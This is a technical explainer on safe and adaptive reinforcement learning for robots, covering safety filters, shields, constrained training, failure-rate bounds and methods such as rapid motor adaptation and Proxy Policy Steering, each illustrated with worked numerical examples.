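$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(s_t, a)) \ge \rho\, h(s_t)$$

A car travelling at speed $v$ with maximum braking $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. If an obstacle is $d$ metres away, a suitable barrier function is

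$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 10 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop. If the obstacle is 20 m away, the margin is 10 m. Suppose $\rho = 0.9$ and the filter acts ten times a second. Coasting for one step reduces the margin to 9 m, which the filter just allows. The next step must leave at least 8.1 m, but coasting would leave only 8 m, so the filter brakes gently, at about 0.5 m/s², and then harder as the car gets closer.

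*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes a *predictive safety filter*, which uses a model to look for a safe continuation after each proposed action and doesn't need a barrier function. The continuation must stay within the limits and end in a set of states where a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, the backup controller could brake to a standstill. If the filter finds no such continuation, it looks for the action closest to the proposed one that has one. To allow for errors in the model, it calculates all the states that errors up to some maximum size could produce, and requires every one of them to be safe.

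The guarantee therefore depends on that maximum. In flights with a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues observed errors of up to 0.1267. Because there were many outliers, they designed the filter for errors only up to 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations. They also softened the limits so that the filter could always find an action. These are reasonable engineering choices, but they mean the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover the real flights.

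### When the road is icy

On ice, the car's brakes might achieve only 2.5 m/s², so it needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. A filter built for dry roads can let it continue at full speed until the obstacle is 10 m away. It would then hit the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 2.5 \times 10} \approx 7.1 \text{ m/s}$$

The filter permits this crash even if its software has no bugs, because its value for $b$ is wrong. A filter built for braking of 2.5 m/s² would be safe on both surfaces but would restrict the car unnecessarily on dry roads, much as wide domain randomisation can make a policy too cautious.

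A safety filter can handle a new layout more easily than a new surface. A filter that measures the distance to an obstacle can work wherever the obstacle is, even if the policy has never seen one there, but it has no such measurement of hidden friction. *SAFTER* (2026), which trains a policy through a safety filter, reports strong performance in new simulated and real layouts but leaves uneven terrain and moving obstacles to future work.

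#### Learning the filter or its model from data

Developers can learn a filter from data when they can't write one by hand. *V-OCBF* (2025) trains its barrier function on recorded data, without a learned model of the dynamics. In one simulated task, its filter used a learned model only to choose actions and had a safety score of 98.3%. A comparison method that also used the learned model to train its barrier function scored 94.6% and earned less reward. The higher score is a measured improvement, but it is still below 100% and doesn't guarantee safety.

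Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, retain a formal guarantee by including uncertainty in their model. Suppose a move on FrozenLake causes no slips in 100 trials. The estimated slip probability is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.6%. At that rate, an agent that made the move 20 times would have about a 52% chance of slipping at least once.

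The method calculates an interval for the probability of each transition that matters to safety, and the shield assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals. The shield also tracks a "violation budget", which is how much probability of breaking the rule the agent is still allowed. The agent can choose an action, or a random mixture of actions, only if the expected budget needed afterwards is no larger than the current budget, even in the worst case.

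The guarantee is that the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and that if they do, the chance of a violation stays below a chosen limit. The method also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability a possible transition can have, because no number of samples can rule out a rare event.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their shields met the required safety level. Shields built from simple estimates frequently earned high rewards but often missed that level when the number of samples was small or moderate. With very few samples, the worst case was sometimes so bad that the method could not construct a shield. They measured safety over only 15 episodes,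 averaged across three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment. Neither the proof nor the experiment applies if the dynamics change after sampling, for example when a dry road freezes.

#### Shields that adapt to new dynamics

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for changing conditions. The system estimates the current dynamics from recent movements and uses the estimate to predict where each of the policy's proposed actions will lead. It then subtracts a safety margin, which it calculates from recent prediction errors using *conformal prediction*. If errors have been large, the robot must stay further from obstacles. If no proposed action passes, the system executes the one with the best safety score, even though it has not certified that action.

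Simulated robots were trained with gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction settings between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested with extra obstacles and settings from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. Combining the shield with training that discouraged the policy from risky actions consistently achieved high returns with few violations. Either one alone was less reliable.

Their theorem is weaker than these results might suggest. It limits the average share of steps with a violation to

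$$\delta + \bar{\epsilon}(1 - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which prediction errors exceed the margin, set to 2% in the experiments. The number $\bar{\epsilon}$ covers the remaining risk, such as having no safe action to choose, and the theorem establishes only that it lies between 0 and 1. If it were 0.1, the limit would be 11.8%. If it were 1, the limit would be 100%, which rules out nothing. Kwon and colleagues themselves warn of "false confidence" when conditions are more extreme than the data used to train the predictor.

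An adaptive shield must also detect a change in conditions while a safe action still exists. If a car first brakes on ice 10 m from an obstacle, the shield may quickly detect that the brakes are weak, but by then it is too late to stop.

### Constrained and robust training

*Constrained training* gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 for every crash, and limits the expected cost:

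$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A common method maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda(J_C(\pi) - d)$. It raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ while the cost exceeds the limit $d$ and lowers it while the cost is below $d$.

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost even if its failures are concentrated in particular conditions. A limit of 0.01 crashes per trip allows a car that crashes on 1% of trips on every kind of road. It also allows a car that never crashes on dry roads but always crashes on icy ones, if 1% of training trips are on icy roads. If this second car moves to a region where 20% of trips are on icy roads, it will crash on 20% of its trips.

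Even the limit on the average is not certain to hold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that training with a penalty weight often works well but can't provably guarantee safety at any particular time. The agent may also need to break the limits during training to learn what they are. Kwon and colleagues compared their system with several constrained methods, which they gave the true friction and other hidden settings. Some of these methods still violated the constraints often, while others kept violations low but learned the task poorly.

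Robust training optimises a policy for the worst environment in a stated set. An exact solution would guarantee a minimum expected return in every environment in that set. Like a shield's guarantee, this would depend on a model, so a set containing only dry roads would provide no guarantee on ice. Because the minimum applies to expected return, it doesn't rule out an occasional crash unless the reward penalises crashes heavily enough.

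Exact solutions are rarely available. Xu and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A standard simplification lets the worst case vary independently for each state and action. For the car, the brakes could be weak at one speed and strong at another, in whatever pattern does the most harm. Real roads may never behave like that, so the policy can become too cautious. When developers train a neural network on the problem instead, they usually have no proof that it has found the policy with the best worst-case performance.

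### Bounding the failure rate of a policy

A developer can bound a policy's failure rate without modelling the environment. Suppose a frozen policy has no failures in 300 independent test contexts, with one episode in each. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a policy is tested in 300 contexts without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Establishing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 contexts without a failure, which is one reason testing alone is an inefficient way to show that serious accidents are very rare.

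The claim covers only the distribution from which the developer drew the contexts. If 0.5% of roads in that distribution are icy and the car crashes on all of them but on no others, it still has a 22% chance of passing 300 tests, because the sample may contain no ice. Its failure rate on that distribution is below 1%, but the test sets no limit on its failure rate where ice is common.

Choosing a policy by its test results weakens the claim, as choosing an uncertainty threshold that way does. If a developer tests 20 policies on the same 300 contexts and picks one with no failures, a simple correction is to divide the 5% error probability by 20, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 2%.

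*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this correction to a policy chosen by training, where the number of possible policies may be infinite. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The developer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies before seeing the training contexts, and training produces a new distribution $Q$. If failure costs 1 and success costs 0, one common form of the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ training contexts:

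$$C(Q) \le \hat{C}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat{C}(Q)$ is the average failure rate in training, and $C(Q)$ is the expected failure rate in new contexts from the same distribution. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)$ measures how far training has moved $Q$ from its starting point $P$. A policy that fits 200 particular levels may have a low training failure rate, but the bound is weak if fitting them moved $Q$ far from $P$.

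With 1,000 training contexts, a 2% failure rate on them, $\delta = 0.05$ and a KL term of 10, the PAC-Bayes limit on the failure rate is about 11%. If the KL term is 1,000, which is plausible for a large network with an uninformative starting distribution, the limit rises to about 73%. A separate test with 20 failures in 1,000 contexts gives a limit of about 2.9%. A separate test is usually better when contexts are easy to generate. PAC-Bayes is more useful when they are scarce, because the developer can train on all of them and still obtain a bound, and can also train the policy to minimise that bound.

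Strictly speaking, the bound applies to a system that draws its policy at random from $Q$, so a developer who wants to deploy one fixed network needs an additional argument. The simpler test bound does not have this restriction, and it applies equally to a retrained policy, a shielded one or one that consults a language model, because it depends only on whether the complete system succeeds.

### Using the filter during training as well

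A policy trained without a filter may repeatedly attempt actions that the filter blocks. This can cause *chattering*, in which the robot moves jerkily because it keeps pushing against a limit and being corrected. Training with the filter lets the policy learn how the filter will change the effects of its actions.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. Its position limits lay slightly inside the full path, so perfect tracking would break them. For their combined training method, they filtered the drone's actions, penalised it in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and started every episode from a state the filter had certified. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states. The maximum return was 250:

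| Training method | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| ordinary, with the best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| filtered, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| filtered, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

With the filter active, no version broke a limit in the final simulated tests. Filtering during training improved the return over ordinary training, but by only about 4 points when ordinary training used a well-chosen penalty, and returns typically varied by about 14. Filtering reduced training violations much more, which matters when training on a real robot. Filtered training with a correction penalty of 1 also reduced abrupt control changes by about half compared with ordinary training.

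The return of 31.2 shows how dependent a policy can become on its filter. A correction penalty of 10 removed this dependence on average but slightly lowered the return. Every version still broke limits when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, so a good return without it was not evidence of safety.

In tests on the real drone, with five flights per version, a simple penalty again provided most of the improvement. With the filter active, the ordinary policy averaged 263.5 out of 375, the policy with a violation penalty 311.7, and the best policy trained with the filter 316.1.

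Other experiments support training with a filter if the filter is sound. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested a filter with strict guarantees on two tasks, with five runs each, and the filter prevented every violation during training. The paper also proves that a filter need not reduce the best achievable performance, provided it allows enough safe behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter helped a drifting car learn faster and earn a higher reward. Early in training, though, the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes ended prematurely, despite heavy corrections from the filter.

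When the filter changes an action, the developer also has to decide whether the algorithm should learn from the proposed action or the executed one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimate on the executed action, because that action produced the outcome. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's choices, must record the proposed action instead. This treats the filter as part of the environment, which is consistent as long as the filter stays in place.

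Researchers disagree about whether a safety filter used in training should stay in place at deployment. Yang and colleagues train with a filter and a safety reward, then remove the filter. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it, which saves computation and avoids relying on noisy sensor estimates at run time. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the robot keeps the same learned filter in training and deployment, and the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. Keeping the filter is the better choice when safety is critical, because it provides a guarantee under stated conditions, whereas removing it leaves only an improvement measured in tests. If the filter is itself learned, the guarantee also depends on how accurately it was learned.

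### Are extrinsic methods safer?

The best argument that extrinsic methods are safer is that a shield can be much simpler than the policy it protects. An engineer can check a water-tank model that consists of a few rules, but probably can't verify a large neural network directly. The shield also protects against mistakes the policy makes confidently, because it checks the action rather than the policy's uncertainty. Retraining alone offers no comparable protection unless someone verifies the new policy afterwards.

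This argument supports shields, not extrinsic methods in general. Best-of-$N$ sampling, guidance and language-model advice also leave the policy frozen, but they don't have to include a safety rule or a valid model. They may choose a dangerous action because it has a high verifier score. Shields can also be part of training, as the drone experiments show. The guarantee comes from a correct check on every action, and the proof holds whether the policy was trained with that check or the check was added later.

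ASK does not guarantee safe behaviour, although its full name includes the word "Safety". It queries a language model when the policy is uncertain, and Monteiro and colleagues describe this uncertainty as "a trigger for intervention rather than as a calibrated decision signal". ASK therefore misses mistakes that the policy makes confidently, and the language model can also give bad advice.

Suppose a policy would make a fatal move at 2% of steps. The trigger catches three quarters of those moves, and the language model corrects 90% of the ones it sees. The trigger also fires at 20% of the other steps, where the model replaces a safe move with a fatal one 1% of the time. The total risk per step is then

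$$0.5\% + 0.15\% + 0.196\% \approx 0.85\%$$

The three terms are the fatal moves that the trigger missed, those that the model failed to correct, and those that the model introduced. Over a 14-move route, the chance of a fatal mistake falls from about 25% to 11%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but every number in the calculation could change on new maps, and ASK does not limit how much worse they could get.

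A developer could test the complete system on 300 independent maps to bound its failure rate on that kind of map. If the ice isn't slippery, a shield that checked every move against the map would prevent every fall.

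## Adapting to changed conditions and new goals after training

A robot that walks well on dry ground may later have to cross ice, fetch a different object or stay out of a room it used to enter. Developers can train a policy that copes without any adjustment, or they can let something adjust after the original training:

| What changes after the original training | Example | What the developer must provide | Intrinsic or extrinsic? |
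|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a policy trained with domain randomisation | training across a wide range of conditions | intrinsic |
| the policy's memory | a policy that estimates friction from its last few movements | training in which memory is useful | training like that of an intrinsic method, but adjustment at inference |
| a small added module | a network that corrects a frozen policy's actions | training for the module, usually with data from the new task | extrinsic, because the policy stays frozen, but with a new training run |
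| the policy's weights | further training in the new environment | rewards or demonstrations there | neither, if the weights change during deployment |

Only the policy that never changes fits one label cleanly.

### When a fixed policy lacks information

A fixed robust policy has to compromise when it can't tell which conditions it is in, such as whether the floor is ice or carpet. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a policy can have this problem even when its observations contain all the information it needs.

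Their example is a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time, or read a map. With only a few training zoos, it can memorise their maps and succeed every time, so training favours the map. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows. A new map shows where the otters are, but the robot has trained on too few maps to read it reliably.

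Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observed decision problem. The training evidence $\mathcal{D}$ is consistent with many possible environments $M$. A test episode is then like one in which somebody picks $M$ at random from those possibilities without telling the agent which one it is. The expected test return is

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

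This assumes that the true environment comes from the prior distribution behind $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$.

In one experiment, an agent had to keep guessing the label of a picture of clothing until it was right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. DQN learned to repeat its first guess even after losing a point for it. A version that moved on to its next most likely label did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

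Suppose a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36, and an episode allows 20 guesses:

| Strategy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| always guess "shirt" | 7.2 |
| guess at random every time, "shirt" 57% of the time | 0.96 |
| guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |

The best strategy needs memory. Without memory, the best strategy is to choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere isn't a reliable substitute, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be about each picture.

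The theory shows that the policy with the best training return may not have the best expected test return, even when training and test contexts come from the same distribution. A policy doesn't always need memory, however. If one policy is optimal in every environment that remains possible, the agent can follow it.

Ghosh and colleagues also developed a training method, LEEP, based on this theory. It trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy favours any action to which at least one of the four assigns a high probability. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO on three and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's test return fell below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. However, the policies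 LEEP combines have no memory, so these results don't directly test the benefit of adapting during an episode.

### Inferring conditions from recent experience

*Rapid motor adaptation* gives a walking robot this ability. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed it for a four-legged robot in three steps:

1. In simulation, an encoder compresses 17 numbers, including the robot's load, motor strength and friction, into 8. The base policy receives these 8 numbers along with the robot's state, and PPO trains the encoder and policy together.
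2. A second network, the *adaptation module*, learns to estimate the 8 numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. During this training, the robot walks using the module's own estimates, so the module also learns from situations that its errors cause.
3. On the real robot, which has no direct measurement of these conditions, the module updates its estimate ten times a second. The base policy chooses joint positions a hundred times a second.

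The method works because the same motor command moves a joint differently under a heavy load or on a slippery floor. No network weights change during use.

In simulated tests, Kumar and colleagues changed the conditions at random, about once every 100 steps:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| fixed policy trained with domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
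| base policy with the 8 numbers optimised from runs in the test environment | 41.7% |
| base policy with the adaptation module | 73.5% |
| base policy with the true 8 numbers | 76.2% |

The base policy did almost as well with the adaptation module as with the true values. Without the module, it did worse than the fixed policy, probably because it had learned to depend on information it no longer received. The method that optimised the 8 numbers used 40,000 samples from the test environment but was too slow for conditions that kept changing. It might do much better after a single lasting change.

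The simulated tests went only slightly beyond the training ranges, with loads of up to 7 kg compared with 6 kg in training. Kumar and colleagues report that the real robot successfully carried 12 kg, about its own weight. It also crossed an oily patch in 90% of attempts and descended outdoor stairs in 70%, although it had not been trained on stairs.

The adaptation module receives states and actions but no rewards, so it can't discover that the goal has changed. *In-context* agents can, at least in principle. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines such an agent as a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$ with fixed weights $\theta$ and a growing record of experience:

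$$C_t = \big((s_0, a_0, r_0), \ldots, (s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\big)$$

If an agent gets no reward at a red cross, a record of that result gives it a reason to try a blue ring next. The agent must first have learned to use such records, which usually means training on many tasks with different goals.

Experiments with randomised dynamics can mislead readers about the value of memory. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid where a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall. After a few steps, the agent's position already suggests which way the wind blows. Once the agent is moving along that wall, the wind barely affects it. In both cases, memory adds little to a prediction of the next step.

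They measure how much knowing the hidden context $\theta$ would improve that prediction, given the current state and action:

$$I(\theta; s' \mid s, a)$$

In the wind experiment, the average difference between the possible winds was 0.871 when every position and wind was weighted equally, and 0.620 at the positions the agent visited. It fell to 0.077 after accounting for what could be inferred about the wind from those positions. Moving the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps raised this last figure from 0.078 to 0.411, because its position then gave less information about the wind.

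A small benefit from memory on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that memory is useless elsewhere. Smirnov and colleagues used random actions in simple simulations and didn't train any policies, so developers would need to repeat the measurement with their own policy.

### Practice in the new environment

Sometimes an agent can practise in its new environment for many episodes before its performance matters much. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) analyse how much pre-training can help with and without this practice. They assume that training and test environments come from the same distribution and share a finite set of states and actions, and that the agent isn't told which environment it is in.

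Their first theorem shows that, without practice, near-optimal performance in each test environment cannot be guaranteed in general. The proof uses environments that require opposite actions, much like Biedenkapp's two-context example. It covers only policies that act on the current state and step number, so a policy with memory could still do better if the start of an episode reveals which environment it is in.

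A near-optimal average across environments is a more realistic aim. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best average using a number of training environments proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the allowed error requires about four times as many environments.

When an agent has $K$ episodes of practice, its regret is totalled over all of them. For some sets of environments, even perfect knowledge of the distribution provably can't reduce this total by more than a factor of 16 when $K$ is very large. An agent without that knowledge can eventually learn what it needs from practice.

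Earlier training can help much more when practice is short. Their algorithm for this case works as follows:

1. Before deployment, it finds a small set of policies that includes a good one for nearly every likely environment, and stores each policy's expected return.
2. In the new environment, it runs the policy with the highest expected return.
3. If the actual average return differs too much from the expected one, it discards that policy and tries the next.

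After earlier training, the limit on total regret over $K$ episodes is $\sqrt{CK}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $C$ is the number of environments that together account for nearly all the probability. Without earlier training, the usual limit is $\sqrt{SAHK}$, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. If an agent can't see which of 16 FrozenLake maps it is on, and there are 64 cells, 4 actions and 100 steps per episode, earlier training lowers the limit by a factor of $\sqrt{25{,}600/16} = 40$.

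Ye and colleagues call the practice stage "fine-tuning", but their algorithm discards stored policies and never updates weights. The guarantee doesn't cover distribution shift, such as ice that never appeared in training.

### Adding a module to a frozen policy

A *residual policy* is a small network that corrects a frozen policy. The frozen policy proposes an action, the small network receives the observation and the proposal, and the robot executes the sum:

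$$a = a_{\text{base}} + f(o, a_{\text{base}})$$

Developers train $f$ with rewards or demonstrations from the new task. $f$ can produce actions that the frozen policy would never output, but it acts only after the frozen policy has selected a movement. If that movement passes an obstacle on the left and the robot must pass on the right, $f$ has to undo the whole movement.

A *learned noise input* influences the action before the policy generates it. A diffusion or flow-matching policy starts from random noise, so a small network can choose that noise to get a better action. DSRL trains this network by reinforcement learning. The frozen policy still generates the action, which keeps movements plausible but limits the system to actions the policy can already generate.

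DSRL also needs successes to learn from. *Proxy Policy Steering* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that DSRL improved a robot's ability to wipe a pot, which the frozen policy could sometimes do, but didn't help the robot load a coffee machine, which the frozen policy always failed to do.

### Proxy Policy Steering

Ning and colleagues designed Proxy Policy Steering (PPS) to teach a frozen policy new behaviour from a few demonstrations. Their main base policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, has about 3 billion weights and generates actions by flow matching. At each step, it predicts a velocity $v_{\text{base}}$ that moves a noisy action towards a finished one. PPS adds two small networks, or *proxies*, with 32 million weights each:

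1. The *reference proxy* learns to copy the base policy's velocities on observations from the new task.
2. The *task proxy* starts as a copy of the reference proxy and learns from 50 demonstrations of the task.
3. At every step of generating an action, the system adds the difference between the two proxies to the base velocity:

$$v = v_{\text{base}} + \gamma\,(v_{\text{task}} - v_{\text{ref}})$$

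The number $\gamma$ sets the steering strength, and Ning and colleagues used 0.4 for every task. If the proxies agree, the base policy acts as usual.

Using two proxies cancels some of their errors. Suppose the base velocity is 1.0 and the demonstrations should raise it to 2.0, but a small network makes both values 0.5 too high. The reference proxy then gives 1.5 and the task proxy 2.5. Their difference is 1.0, the correct change. Subtracting the base velocity from the task proxy's velocity would instead give 1.5, which includes the small network's error. In simulation, using the base velocity in place of the reference proxy's lowered average success from 64% to 55%. Training the task proxy from scratch, so that the proxies no longer shared their errors, lowered it to 48%.

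The formula corresponds to multiplying the base policy's action probabilities by $(\pi_{\text{task}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\gamma$ separately at each noise level. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't generally produce the same distribution as applying the correction once to finished actions. The formula is therefore exact only for the correction applied at each noise level.

PPS raised success by an average of 55 percentage points across eight real tasks, with 10 attempts each, and four simulated tasks, with 100 attempts each. On four of the real tasks, including folding jeans and putting a flower in a vase, the base policy never succeeded and PPS sometimes did. Ten failures in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so they don't prove that the base policy was incapable of any one task. With an older base policy, $\pi_0$, PPS raised average success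 on the real tasks from 5% to 55%.

These gains are far larger than chance would explain. Unlike selection among samples, PPS can use the demonstrations to learn about actions the base policy rarely or never produces.

Its main competitor was *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it:

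$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and $B$ has 8 columns, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. PPS outperformed LoRA with the same number of trainable weights and took 2.9 hours to train instead of 16.3. It added 6 milliseconds to generating each short sequence of actions.

However, the advantage depends on the number of trainable weights. With eight times as many, LoRA matched the 64% that PPS achieved in simulation with its smallest proxies. The comparison may also understate what DSRL can do, because the version tested learned from a small fixed dataset without new practice. On an easier benchmark task, PPS and DSRL both raised $\pi_0$'s success from 17% to 100%. On the two hardest simulated tasks, a small policy trained from scratch did nearly as well as PPS when both had about 200 demonstrations.

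PPS can also supply information that the base policy lacks, because the proxies may have additional inputs. In one simulated task, the proxies used sound to identify which of three phones was ringing, while the base policy had only visual input. Each pair of proxies handles one task, and the method needs a strong base policy. These results come from the method's developers, so independent tests would be valuable, especially on tasks the testers choose.

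### Preparing a control during training

*Policy Gradient Guidance* also changes a policy by comparing two sets of action probabilities, but it builds both into the policy during training. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, gave PPO an extra branch that ignores the current state and represents the policy's general habits. The combined policy is

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a)^{1-\gamma}\, \pi(a \mid s)^{\gamma}$$

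With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary policy. Increasing $\gamma$ favours actions that are more likely in the current state than in general. Suppose an agent moves left 80% of the time in general but only 60% of the time in this state. With $\gamma = 3$, it moves right 83% of the time there.

A user can change $\gamma$ without retraining, but only if the developer has already trained the extra branch. An ordinary frozen policy has no such branch, so this method of inference-time control depends on changes made during training.

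Qi and colleagues first trained the branch by hiding the state in 10% of updates. On two simple tasks with discrete actions, raising $\gamma$ as far as 20 improved performance, especially for policies saved early in training. On six simulated tasks with continuous movements, most policies did best with $\gamma$ between 1 and 1.05. They got better results by training with $\gamma = 1.1$ and never hiding the state. Test performance then usually improved as $\gamma$ rose, but it dropped sharply at 1.3 on the more complex tasks.

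Qi and colleagues evaluated each policy on the task it was trained for, so their results don't show whether the control helps in new conditions. The control also can't specify a new goal. If a policy strongly favours moving towards the wrong object, raising $\gamma$ may only reinforce that behaviour.

### Changing the weights and losing old skills

*Test-time fine-tuning* continues training in the new environment. The agent acts, receives rewards and estimates the *advantage* $A$, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. It then adjusts its weights $\theta$, with a small step size $\eta$:

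$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This raises the probability of actions that went better than expected and lowers the probability of those that went worse. Repeating it can teach the policy behaviour that no adjustment of its memory would produce. However, the agent needs rewards during use, and a robot may damage itself while collecting them. Kumar and colleagues warn that even three to five minutes of walking data may be impractical to gather if the robot keeps falling. PAD doesn't need these rewards because it trains on a different task, but it can't learn a new goal that way.

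Fine-tuning can also erase old skills, which researchers call *forgetting*. The same weights produce many behaviours, so an update that improves performance on new data can damage behaviour that the data doesn't cover.

In one test by Ning and colleagues, a person unfolded a pair of jeans when a robot was halfway through folding them. After LoRA fine-tuning, the robot kept making movements like those in the demonstrations, even though they no longer suited the situation. With PPS, it repaired the fold and finished the task. Across their disturbance tests, success fell by 15.8 percentage points with LoRA and 7.8 with PPS. It fell by 26.1 points when they replaced the reference proxy with the base policy, so leaving the original weights alone doesn't by itself preserve a policy's skills.

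These tests measured recovery within the newly trained tasks. Rerunning the adapted policy on old tasks would also show whether it had forgotten more widely. Removing a LoRA adapter or switching off PPS restores the original policy exactly but also removes the new skill. Developers commonly mix old tasks into the new training as a precaution when the old environments are still available.

An early goal may also persist after fine-tuning, as it did in Brown and Young's mazes. A developer therefore needs to test both that useful skills remain and that the old goal is gone.

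Memory and weight changes can also work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies both in language-model agents and concludes that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its retained experience.

### New dynamics, new goals and new prohibitions

The approaches suit different changes:

| Approach | New dynamics | New goal | New prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
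| fixed robust policy | works within its training range, often cautiously | works if the goal is an input and training covered similar goals | works only if training included a similar rule and the policy can observe that it applies |
| memory | can adjust within a second | needs rewards or instructions in memory, and training on varied goals | needs the same preparation, with no guarantee of obedience |
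| added module | needs data from the new conditions | can learn from demonstrations or rewards | can learn to avoid violations, with no guarantee |
| fine-tuning | suits lasting changes, if practice is safe | can learn from demonstrations or rewards, with a risk of forgetting | may need experience of violations, with no guarantee |

Memory is the most promising choice for handling new dynamics when conditions change quickly and the developer can simulate similar ones. Fine-tuning is more attractive when a change lasts and the simulator doesn't cover it. For instance, a robot that steps onto ice has to react at once, but one with a permanently damaged leg has time to practise.

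The choice of method for a new goal depends mainly on whether the policy already has the necessary skills. If it does, steering may be enough, with guidance from either Liu and colleagues' VLS method or a person. When Chan and Kao inserted movement tokens in 20 different scenes, the policy's next choice became more predictable, but the variety of its choices soon recovered. This suggests it could still adjust the rest of the movement to the scene. If the skills are missing, they can be learned from demonstrations through PPS or fine-tuning.

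If a robot is newly forbidden to enter the kitchen, fifty demonstrations of it staying out don't show that entry is forbidden, and it might still go in if its usual route is blocked. A penalty for entering helps only if training includes situations in which the robot would otherwise enter. VLS can include the rule as a soft constraint, which makes violations less likely but doesn't prevent them. A shield can prevent them if its model has the correct kitchen location and stopping distance for the robot.

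## Comparing costs and choosing between the approaches

Retraining usually takes a lot of resources once, while an added component takes fewer to set up but uses extra computation whenever it acts. The number of decisions the system will make mostly determines which approach uses fewer resources overall, although a tight time limit can rule out an added component even when it would use fewer.

### What each approach pays for

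| When the cost arises | Retraining the policy | Adding a component |
|---|---|---|
| before deployment | building or extending a simulator, training runs (including failed ones), validating the new policy | training or writing a verifier, tuning thresholds, validating the combined system |
| at every decision | nothing extra, unless the new network is larger or slower | extra proposals, predictions or queries, and the delay they cause |
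| when conditions change | another training run and another validation | updating and retesting the component |

Augmenting a policy at inference time can still require a lot of training before deployment. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) used eight high-end GPUs to train a verifier with 7 billion weights on 20 million automatically generated comparisons between robot actions. The verifier raised a frozen policy's success rate by 25 percentage points on real-world tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions. An added component may also need retraining when the robot changes. On a new robot set-up, fine-tuning both the verifier and the policy worked 7% better than fine-tuning the policy alone.

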